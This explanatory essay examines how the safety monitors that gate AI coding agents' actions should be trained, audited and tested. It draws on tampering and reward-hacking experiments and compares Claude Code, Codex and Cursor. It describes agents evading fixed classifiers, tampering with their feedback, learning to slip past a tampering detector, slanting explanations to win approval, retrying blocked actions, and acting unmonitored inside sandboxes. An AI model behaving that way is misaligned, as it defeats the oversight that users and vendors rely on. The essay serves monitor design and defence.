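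However, Google counts any warning that developers don't act on as a "false positive", even if the warning is correct. One check flagged extra arguments to a function that accepts only one kind of placeholder, "%s". According to Google, developers reported every week that the check was wrong, because they had used other placeholders and thought they had the same number of arguments as placeholders. The team changed the message to explain that only "%s" works, and the reports stopped. Override training would have used the same reports as evidence against showing the warning.

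Google also found that letting each developer hide warnings concealed faults in the checkers. When it removed that option, people began to complain, and the complaints revealed that a C++ checker had been running on Objective-C code. Objective-C developers had been hiding its results. A monitor that adapts quietly to each user could conceal its own faults in the same way.

Tricorder makes the best case for collecting false-positive marks and acting on them quickly. But the marks go to a person who can tell a wrong check from a badly worded one, so they support updating the monitor by hand. Monitors also shouldn't copy Google's thresholds. In the earlier worked example, a rule that switched off any check with a not-useful rate above 25% would have removed the block on backup deletions, 90% of which were dangerous. Google can use such a rule because its engineers can usually correct a missed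 bug easily by issuing a new release.

### Corrections that nobody acted on

A monitor that is updated by hand keeps its errors until somebody corrects them. In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of police officers beating a man on the ground. Meta removed it 16 months later because it matched an image in a bank of prohibited content, which the company uses to find and delete copies automatically. A reviewer had added the cartoon to the bank by mistake.

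The Oversight Board, an independent body that can overturn Meta's decisions, reviewed the case in *Colombian police cartoon* (2022). By the time the Board took it up, 215 users had appealed against removals of the image, and 210 of them had won. The cartoon stayed in the bank, so the software could go on deleting it. The appeals had set off an automatic alert to Meta's engineers, but a month later nobody had reviewed the entry. Meta removed the cartoon from the bank only after the Board selected the case.

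The case shows how badly a fixed system can fail. The evidence was overwhelming and the correction was simple, but people were still having legitimate political speech removed because an employee had yet to make the change. Software that updated itself after the first dozen successful appeals would have spared most of them.

Those appeals were much better evidence than overrides, though, because each label came from a reviewer who had examined the image and decided that it broke no rule, not from the user who wanted it restored. Removing the cartoon from the bank would also have affected only copies of the cartoon, whereas retraining a monitor can change its response to actions that nobody complained about. The case supports fast updates, perhaps even automatic ones, based on independent decisions. It doesn't support treating the 215 complaints themselves as labels, although doing so would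 have given nearly the same answer here.

Meta's response in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes an "appeals circuit breaker" that suspends a bank entry after a small number of successful appeals and a reasonable success rate, until someone reviews the entry again. More of the teams that run the banks were expected to adopt it. Some established banks already flagged entries with many appeals within 48 hours. The Board had asked Meta to publish the banks' error rates, but Meta declined, arguing that they would give an incomplete picture.

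A monitor's vendor could set similar deadlines, but should be more careful about suspending blocks. If Meta suspends a correct entry, a prohibited image stays up until the review, whereas a user may lose a database if a vendor suspends a correct block on deletions.

### Four and a half hours of human blocking

The strongest experimental evidence for learning from human decisions comes from video games. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) wanted an agent to learn a game without ever making certain mistakes, which they called catastrophes. The agent had to keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen in Pong, avoid shooting its own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and avoid dying on the first level in Road Runner.

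For the first 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame of the slowed-down game. Whenever the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the person substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. The software recorded each situation, the agent's chosen action and whether the person had blocked it. Saunders and colleagues trained a classifier on these records and set its threshold low enough to miss as few catastrophes as possible. The classifier then replaced the person for another 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed and didn't change during that time.

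Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the classifier, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong classifier also worked on every other agent the researchers tried, including one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. A fixed monitor can therefore work on new and even hostile agents, at least when the danger is easy to recognise.

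Road Runner was harder because an agent can score more by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level, where points are easier to get than on the second. The first version of the classifier kept deaths rare until, after 16 million frames, the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The classifier didn't flag this as dangerous, and deaths rose almost to the rate seen without oversight.

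Saunders and colleagues then searched the classifier's 20,000 training frames for wrong labels, spent 20 minutes correcting them, and retrained it. Deaths fell to 0.0001 per frame, compared with an average of 0.002 for the first version and 0.005 with no oversight. The fiftyfold reduction that the paper reports therefore came from the second attempt, which corrected old labels without collecting any new ones. The agent did get past a frozen classifier, but mistakes in the labels seem to have been a large part of the reason.

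The labels in this experiment differ from overrides in almost every important way. Two of the researchers supplied them, and neither had any wish to see the agent's action go ahead. They judged each action before any monitor had given a verdict, and they labelled the actions they allowed as well as those they blocked. Even so, the data needed cleaning. The experiment supports training a monitor on the decisions of attentive people who see every action. An override log wouldn't have helped with the failure in Road Runner, because the classifier had allowed the fatal moves.

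### Why watching everything is expensive

Saunders and colleagues also work out what such labels cost. The human time needed is

*C* = *t* × ρ × *N*,

where *t* is the time to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophe, and *N* is the number of catastrophes the classifier needs to see. In Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to about 4.4 hours. If the agent had already learned to avoid most catastrophes, ρ would have been about 100,000 and the same training set would have taken 110 days.

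Coding agents are in the second position. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to judge each action. Collecting 120 dangerous examples by reviewing every action would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of one person's work. In Pong, 120 examples were enough only because the danger was simple.

The best reason to want labels from blocked actions is that the monitor has already picked out the suspicious cases, which makes ρ much smaller, and users review them without being paid. Saunders and colleagues suggest calling on the human only when the agent is near danger or in an unfamiliar situation, but they add that whatever decides when to ask must never miss a catastrophe. A monitor that misses 17% of dangerous actions doesn't meet that condition, so its log can supplement a wider set of labels but can't replace it.

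The data also depend on which agent produces them. In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) repeated the approach in simple grid worlds, where an agent has to reach a goal without stepping into fire or water. They compared classifiers trained on human oversight of two agents, one of which planned ahead using a learned model of its surroundings. With 1,000 steps of human oversight, the classifier trained on the planning agent was right 89% of the time, and the other 78%.

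The planning agent's data mainly reduced false alarms. Prakash and colleagues say it also gave higher recall on average, but in their own figures, recall across four sizes of training set averaged 98% with the planning agent and 98.5% with the other.

High recall on a test set didn't guarantee safety in use, either. In the water-avoidance task, the classifier for the ordinary agent had a measured 96% recall, yet the agent still reached a catastrophic state 157 times with a classifier in place, compared with 188 times without one. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The agent may have later reached situations unlike those in the test set, which would be another reason to keep collecting labels after the monitor is in use.

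### Keeping up with a proposer that learns

Saunders and colleagues propose handling such changes with several periods of human oversight, so that the classifier gets new examples as the agent's behaviour shifts. The same idea applies to the reward models that developers use to train language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, as a model trained against a fixed learned reward, its score on that reward kept rising, but its score by the standard the reward was meant to imitate rose at first and then fell. Fresh labels on the model's current output can show where the learned reward no longer matches that standard.

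This is a good argument against leaving any monitor unchanged while a proposer trains against it, but the source of the new labels still matters. In the hospital simulation by Adam and colleagues, yearly updates beat a frozen model only when the labels were clean. Frequent updates help when the labels are independent of the system being corrected, and overrides are not independent of it.

A vendor can also update the checker it uses in training without changing the monitor that users rely on. Trębacz and colleagues' post about code review recommends keeping the two separate. A training-time checker can be oversensitive, since its false alarms don't bother users, and it can use extra information about the task. A deployed reviewer has to work out what the developer wanted and keep the developer's trust. They warn that using one model for both jobs could make it fail at both.

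Trębacz and colleagues also look for signs that OpenAI's code generator is learning to get past its reviewer, which is built on the same underlying model. Authors changed their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on changes written entirely by Codex, and after 53% of its comments on those written by people. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both, but acknowledge that there is no clean way to measure this. The comparison also covers only the comments the reviewer made, so it can't detect bugs that the reviewer has stopped noticing.

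## Designs that keep the monitor separate from training

A vendor needs evidence from outside its monitor to find out what the monitor no longer detects, and overrides can help gather that evidence without being used as training labels. An override can release a blocked action, and repeated overrides can prompt someone to write an exception or review the case. The vendor then changes the monitor only in a tested release, using labels from people who have examined the actions themselves.

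### One override, one action

When the developer overrides the block on her force push, that push runs and the monitor doesn't change. If she was tired or misled, her override may cause one accident, but it doesn't make the same accident more likely for everyone else.

The software should still send the retry through the monitor, as Codex does, because the facts may have changed. Suppose a colleague adds work to the branch after she approves the push but before the agent retries. Her approval was sensible when she gave it, but the push would now delete the colleague's work. A monitor that checks the branch again can catch this.

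The main drawback is that a developer who cleans up ten branches has to override ten blocks, and by the tenth she probably isn't reading them. This step also doesn't protect her from the action she releases, so a vendor may want to refuse overrides for the worst actions. Where Anthropic refuses them, a user who wants to go ahead has to leave the monitored mode or run the command herself. The proposer then can't get such an action approved by persuading her to click, though it could still persuade her to type the command.

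### Exceptions that expire

A developer who keeps overriding the same block probably needs an exception. It should apply only to a specific command, repository, branch and person, and expire on a set date. Repeated overrides can be found in the log, but someone who knows the project should decide whether to grant the exception. If the software created one automatically after five overrides, a proposer could get an exception by repeating a request until the developer had overridden the block five times.

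When users can't make narrow exceptions, they make broad ones. OpenAI recommends rules for precise commands such as "cargo test" over rules for anything that begins with "python" or "curl". Claude Code suspends rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code when the user turns the monitor on, and restores them when the user turns it off. Anthropic admits that any list of such rules will be incomplete.

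Expiry also reduces what a proposer can gain by slanting a request. In the 11-task example, slanting gained the proposer 0.24 for each task it affected, with a one-off deduction of 0.3. The net gain is 2.34 if the exception covers all eleven tasks, and 0.18 if it covers only the first action and a single repeat. Because even the shorter exception rewards slanting, the vendor would have to stop the proposer from wording the request to remove the incentive, for instance by showing the user a standard form that states what the command could destroy.

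Somebody has to write and renew these exceptions, and users will resent renewing the ones they need every day. An exception can also remain in force after the facts that justified it have changed. If a colleague starts using the branch on Wednesday, an exception that runs until Friday lets the agent delete her work. Where the software can check the relevant fact, a condition works better than an expiry date alone. For example, the exception could apply only while nobody else has commits on the branch.

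### Reviewers who see neither the verdict nor the click

The override log goes to independent reviewers, who judge each action without knowing what the monitor or the user decided. This keeps users' haste and their reactions to the monitor out of the labels. To keep the review blind, the vendor has to mix in actions the monitor allowed and cut off each transcript before the monitor's decision.

Reviewers should judge the possible damage separately from whether the user asked for the action. Anthropic used a separate scale for each when it had a model regrade flagged sessions. On the harm scale, 0 meant a fully reversible local action such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 meant something like deleting rows from a production database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to the whole company, such as leaking all its source code. The other scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.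 A force push that the user requested by name could score high on both, and a single label of "safe" or "dangerous" would lose that information.

Reviewers also need a "can't tell" option. They often won't know who else uses a branch, and forcing them to guess would put noise back into the labels. If many of these answers concern the same missing fact, the vendor learns what its monitor should look up.

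Blind review takes a lot of reviewers' time. In OpenAI's snapshot, the monitor denied 7 of every 10,000 actions. At that rate, a vendor whose agents take a million actions a day would have 700 denials to review, which is 58 hours of work a day at five minutes each. Most vendors would have to review a sample. Reviewers also read customers' code and commands, which requires permission. Anthropic drew its flagged sessions only from accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. That seems right, but users who opt in may do different work from other users.

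### How many allowed actions to audit

The log contains only blocks, so reviewers also need an audit sample that includes actions the monitor allowed. Suppose they examine 3,000 randomly drawn allowed actions and find none dangerous. If *p* is the true share of dangerous actions among those allowed, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

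The vendor can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.1% of allowed actions are dangerous. When reviewers find no dangerous actions in a sample of *n*, the upper limit is about 3/*n*. If they find one among the 3,000, the limit rises to about 0.16%.

An audit of this size would quickly expose a broad drift towards leniency, but it is much less likely to catch rare disasters. If one allowed action in 100,000 destroys something irreplaceable, a vendor that allows a million actions a day has about ten disasters daily, yet 97% of its audits will find none of them. To bring the limit down to one in 100,000, reviewers would need a clean sample of about 300,000 actions. At 30 seconds each, that would take 2,500 hours, compared with 25 hours for the sample of 3,000.

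The limit is also weak evidence about recall. Suppose the monitor blocks 500 dangerous actions and allows a million other actions. Under a 0.1% limit, it could have missed as many as 1,000 dangerous actions, so recall could be as low as 33%. To show that recall is at least 90%, the vendor would need a clean sample of about 54,000 allowed actions.

All these figures assume reviewers recognise every dangerous action they see. If they recognise only 80%, the 0.1% limit rises to 0.125%. If they can't recognise some kind of danger at all, a larger sample doesn't help.

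Stratified sampling makes better use of the same reviewers. The vendor divides the allowed actions into groups, or strata, and samples the more worrying groups more heavily. Suppose 10,000 of a million allowed actions are high-stakes, such as deletions, uploads and changes to permissions. If reviewers find nothing dangerous, the limits for each group are as follows:

| | Simple random sample | Stratified sample |
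|---|---|---|
| High-stakes actions reviewed | about 30 | 1,500 |
| Upper limit on dangerous ones | 9.5%, or 950 actions | 0.2%, or 20 actions |
| Routine actions reviewed | about 2,970 | 1,500 |
| Upper limit on dangerous ones | 0.1%, or 1,000 actions | 0.2%, or 2,000 actions |

The vendor accepts a looser limit on routine actions to get a much tighter one on the actions where a miss would do the most damage. It then has to weight each group's rate by that group's share of all actions. If reviewers find three dangerous actions among the 1,500 high-stakes ones and none among the routine ones, the overall estimate is 0.01 × 0.2% + 0.99 × 0%, or 0.002%. Dividing 3 by the 3,000 actions reviewed would give 0.1%, which is fifty times too high.

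The benefit depends on how well the vendor chooses the groups. Grouping actions by appearance would put "python3 setup.py" among the routine ones. Grouping them by whether the monitor's first stage flagged them may work better. The quick first stage of Claude Code's monitor flagged roughly five of the nine dangerous actions that the full monitor went on to allow. On ordinary traffic, the first stage flagged and the second cleared about 8% of actions. More than half of the misses may therefore be in about a twelfth of the allowed traffic, although nine misses is a small sample and Anthropic had tuned the first stage on the same cases. Part of the audit still has to be purely random, to find dangerous actions that neither stage flagged.

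The sample should also include actions that never reach the monitor, such as the large majority of Codex's actions, which run inside its sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model strategically hiding its intent could act there unmonitored.

### Building the next monitor

The vendor builds a candidate for the next release from the adjudicated labels and from synthetic cases, which developers write or generate to represent dangers that rarely arise in ordinary use. The vendor can use this data to retrain the monitor, rewrite its instructions or decide what extra context it needs.

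*Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, assembled examples to evaluate its monitor. The team started with about 12 hours of the company's own coding sessions and removed duplicates of common actions, which left 6,122 labelled examples. It also added synthetic cases in which an agent might read secrets, touch production data, follow untrusted instructions or cause large side effects. A vendor could build training examples the same way, provided it kept them separate from the test set.

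Labels go out of date when the rules change, so the Cursor team had to relabel or rebuild its examples whenever it changed the categories of behaviour that the monitor should recognise. Synthetic cases may also differ from the dangers that agents really produce. Anthropic's monitor missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside, compared with 17% of the 52 real overeager actions. The two sets cover different dangers, so the gap doesn't measure how realistic the synthetic cases are, but it is a reason not to assume that a good score on them will hold in practice.

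Gomes and McPeak also ran the same case several times to check for inconsistent verdicts, which they call flapping. If the monitor allowed a case six times and blocked it four times, the instructions were usually too vague. Flapping is also a safety problem, because a proposer can retry a blocked action. If a monitor blocks a dangerous action 90% of the time and each verdict is independent, a proposer with three attempts gets the action through 27% of the time. Claude Code and Codex both intervene after three denials in a row, which limits this risk but doesn't remove it.

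### The sealed test

The candidate monitor replaces the current one only if its recall stays high on a sealed test set of dangerous cases that its developers have never seen. Someone outside the team should keep the cases and return only the results. Apollo Research had this role when it tested Anthropic's hardened monitor on attacks it had withheld.

Suppose the old monitor catches 880 of 1,000 dangerous actions. At the rates Apollo found, the new monitor would catch about half of the 120 missed actions and miss about 2% of the 880 that the old one caught. It would gain 60 and lose 18, for a total of 922, which raises recall from 88% to about 92%. Anthropic reports a similar improvement, with the miss rate falling from 12% to 7%. That figure combines the withheld attacks with the ones Apollo had shared, so it is weaker evidence than results on the withheld attacks alone. Apollo also designed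 the attacks to find the monitor's weaknesses, so the 7% doesn't estimate how much the monitor misses in ordinary use.

The 18 cases that the old monitor caught and the new one missed deserve as much attention as the net gain of 42. If 15 of them are database deletions, the vendor shouldn't release the new monitor. People should read every such case, and the release rule should require recall not to fall in any severe category. The rule should also limit false alarms, because otherwise a monitor that blocks everything would pass.

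The vendor can't train on the dangerous cases in a sealed set, even though such cases are scarce, and the set becomes less useful as a test the more it is used. Results from a small set are also unreliable, since one extra miss among 52 cases lowers recall by almost two percentage points.

The source of the labels still matters even if the vendor runs every candidate through a good sealed test and discards those that fail, because the test sometimes passes a monitor that has become worse. Suppose every update lowers recall slightly and the test wrongly passes 5% of such updates. The chance that at least one gets through in a year is then 19% with four updates and 93% with weekly updates. Override training tends to produce lenient candidates and is most attractive when updates are frequent, so it would rely on the test far more heavily than a few releases built from reviewers' labels.

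### Separate graders for the proposer

None of this protects the monitor if the vendor also rewards the proposer for getting past it. In OpenAI's experiment on cheating in software tests, a fixed monitor became almost useless for that reason. The vendor therefore needs one grader for training the proposer and a separate monitor for deployment.

Trębacz and colleagues recommended the same split for code review in December 2025. They warn that a code generator that learns to satisfy its grader too well may produce overly cautious or stylised code, which makes later review less useful. For an action monitor, the larger benefit of the split is that the proposer is never rewarded for finding what the deployed monitor misses.

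Two graders can still share blind spots, especially if the vendor builds both from the same model. OpenAI's code generator and reviewer are built from the same model. When Trębacz and colleagues reduced the reviewer's thinking budget, its ability to find known bugs declined faster for code written by Codex than for code written by people. They suggest that one kind of code may be harder to check than the other. A shared blind spot would produce the same pattern, and their test can't distinguish the two explanations.

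### Monitoring without telling the agent

The proposer still learns from a separate monitor if the monitor's findings reach the proposer's reward, context or files. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, proposes silent monitoring, in which the monitor receives records of the agent's actions, tool calls and network activity through a one-way channel. It doesn't query the agent, change its inputs or rewards, or write findings anywhere the agent can read them. Its findings go to a human evaluator, who can watch more closely or stop the run.

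Lu designed this for safety evaluations, where researchers may want to see what an agent does after it escapes an inner sandbox, as long as an outer boundary still holds. A deployed monitor can't be fully silent, because the proposer can learn from every block and the reason given for it. A vendor can still keep the audit silent. Reviewers' labels, the list of known misses and the sealed test should never enter the proposer's training data or any storage it can reach.

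This is easy to get wrong. Codex stores the monitor's session transcripts in a folder on the user's machine by default, and OpenAI suggests that users ask Codex to analyse them before changing permissions. This is a convenient way to find noisy rules, but it also shows the proposer what its monitor has approved and denied.

Lu points out that monitoring outside the agent's feedback loop doesn't correct the agent's behaviour, so other controls have to stop a dangerous action in time. Detailed records also take storage and reviewers' time, and the agent may still work out that it is being monitored.

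### Decoupled approval

Some vendors will want to train the proposer on human approval despite these risks. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to do this that gives the agent less reason to influence the people or equipment that supply the approval.

At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one and asks for approval of the other, called the query. Training then makes the query more or less likely, depending on the approval it received. The agent may happen to tamper with the feedback while it waits, but the action that did the tampering gets no credit for the result.

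Suppose an honest action deserves an approval of 1 and a tampering action deserves 0, but tampering adds 5 to the next feedback. In ordinary training, the agent observes 1 after the honest action and 5 after tampering, so it learns to tamper. Now suppose the agent draws the action it carries out and the action it queries separately, each with an even chance of either option. It tampers half the time, which adds 2.5 on average to the feedback for both queries. The honest query then averages 3.5 and the tampering query 2.5, the same difference of 1 as there would be without tampering.

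For the general case, let *k* be the query, *d* its true approval and *c* the amount that tampering adds. The update to the policy's parameters θ is

θ ← θ + α(*d* + *c*)∇ log π(*k*),

where α is the step size and π(*k*) is the probability that the policy gives to the query. Because *c* doesn't depend on *k*, its contribution averages to zero, and the expected update is the same as it would be without tampering.

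Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D room where an agent collects apples. Two blocks in the room represent the feedback by the distance between them, so the agent can tamper with it by moving a block. The researchers used a trained model to supply the approval:

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
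| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Q-learning and policy gradient are two standard reinforcement learning methods. The agent in the last row gained nothing by moving the blocks, which suggests that the remaining 6% is mostly accidental.

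Before the researchers put the detector into the reward, they checked it on an agent it hadn't seen, and it missed none of the episodes with tampering. The agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes. Uesato and colleagues note that a developer could instead use such a detector to decide whether to deploy the agent. Similarly, a developer can use the sealed test to decide whether to deploy a monitor.

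The proof assumes that tampering raises the feedback for every query equally. A proposer that flatters a user into being more approving in general comes close to meeting this assumption, and decoupling would largely cancel the effect. But a misleading explanation of one force push raises approval for that push in particular. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing and accept that they break the assumption, which they consider too strong for many real settings. They suspect the method could still help if the agent rarely chooses these actions, but they leave proving this to later work.

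Decoupling also makes the overseer's job harder, because she has to judge actions that aren't carried out and never sees how they would have turned out. The method assumes that her approval is accurate, and users' habits with permission prompts give little reason to think theirs would be. A vendor would do better to use the method with trained reviewers than with users who want to get on with their work.

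### Claude Code, Codex and Cursor

The three coding products separate the monitor from the proposer in different ways:

| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the monitor can read | The user's messages, the proposer's tool calls and some checks of the environment | The user's messages, the proposer's visible updates, tool calls and their outputs | The action in context, and files in the workspace |
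| How customers can adjust it | Three editable slots in a fixed template | A policy that users or companies can customise | Not described in Cursor's account |
| Cases used to test it | 10,000 ordinary calls, 52 real overeager actions, 1,000 synthetic attempts, outside attacks | Requests that users had approved, synthetic dangers, outside benchmarks and attacks by testers | 6,122 labelled examples and synthetic dangers |

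In Claude Code, the fixed part of the monitor's template contains instructions for working out what an action really does and judging whether the user authorised it. Customers fill in the template's slots with the systems they trust, the kinds of action to block and the exceptions to allow, so they can add local knowledge without rewriting the rules on authorisation.

Anthropic normally removes the proposer's prose and the tools' output from what the monitor reads. When Anthropic left them in, the monitor did worse on the overeager actions. A version that read only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. When a proposer delegates work to another agent, its instruction appears where a user's message would normally be, so every delegated task would look authorised. Anthropic's monitor therefore checks the work before the proposer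 hands it over and again when the results come back.

Codex's monitor has more information than Anthropic's. For example, it can see whether a job number came from an earlier query or the proposer made it up, which Anthropic's monitor can't always do. But it reads the proposer's visible updates, so it is more exposed to slanted explanations. Trębacz and colleagues report that attacks by people and automated systems misled it into approving some commands, and that they are working on fixes. Cursor's monitor can open the script behind a command such as "python script.py" before it decides, which helps with the opaque commands that users approve without reading.

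Anthropic commissioned an outside comparison from Trajectory Labs, which ran 720 attempts to hijack agents through planted instructions. None succeeded against the Claude models with the monitor on, but those models also resisted nearly all the attacks without it, so the test shows little about the monitor's effect. It shows more about the effect of Codex's monitor, which cut successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from about 137 to 42. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of its monitor, which could change the result.

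Anthropic and OpenAI say they use human decisions to test their monitors. Anthropic collects actions that employees refused, and OpenAI measures friction through users' approvals and overrides. Gomes and McPeak don't mention overrides or say who labelled Cursor's examples.

None of the three says in these accounts whether it uses overrides or false-positive marks as training labels for the monitor. A customer who cares about this would have to ask, and should ask separately whether this feedback changes the monitor's weights, instructions or threshold.

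### Rules for medical devices that keep changing

Regulators have already had to deal with AI systems that change after approval. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. AI devices often don't, so the agency developed predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes its intended changes in advance. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device.

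The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes and the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and assess their impact. A manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application for each one. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also covers when a change still requires a new submission.

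The previous edition, from December 2024, sets requirements that closely resemble a sealed test. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), test data should be independent of the data used for training and tuning, and should generally come from different sites. The manufacturer has to set its acceptance criteria in advance. That edition also covered devices that update themselves automatically, so the FDA didn't treat automatic learning as unacceptable in itself. Under this approach, a vendor could propose override training if it specified beforehand how it would validate each update. It would then have to show that its test could detect a loss of recall, which can't be detected from an override log.

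FDA guidance of this kind is a recommendation, but the plans have a legal basis in section 515C of the federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which exempts a change from a new application if it is consistent with the authorised plan. A study by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, reported by RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, found that most makers of AI-enabled devices don't use these plans.

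Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act addresses the feedback loop more directly. It covers high-risk systems that keep learning after they go on the market. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page as of April 2026, developers must do all they can to remove or limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into the system's later inputs, and must address any feedback loops that remain. Override training fits this description well, since the monitor's blocks determine which actions can produce its next labels. Article 15(5) also requires safeguards, where appropriate, against attempts to manipulate training data, which would cover users who mark blocks as false alarms to loosen the monitor.

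An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Garrigues.

A monitor for an ordinary coding agent doesn't obviously fall into any of those areas, though one that guards an agent running a power grid might. Where Article 15 does apply, it requires developers to achieve a result but doesn't prescribe a test, whereas an FDA plan commits the manufacturer to a specific test before it makes the change. For a monitor, the FDA's approach is easier to check, because an outsider can compare the promised test with the one the vendor ran.
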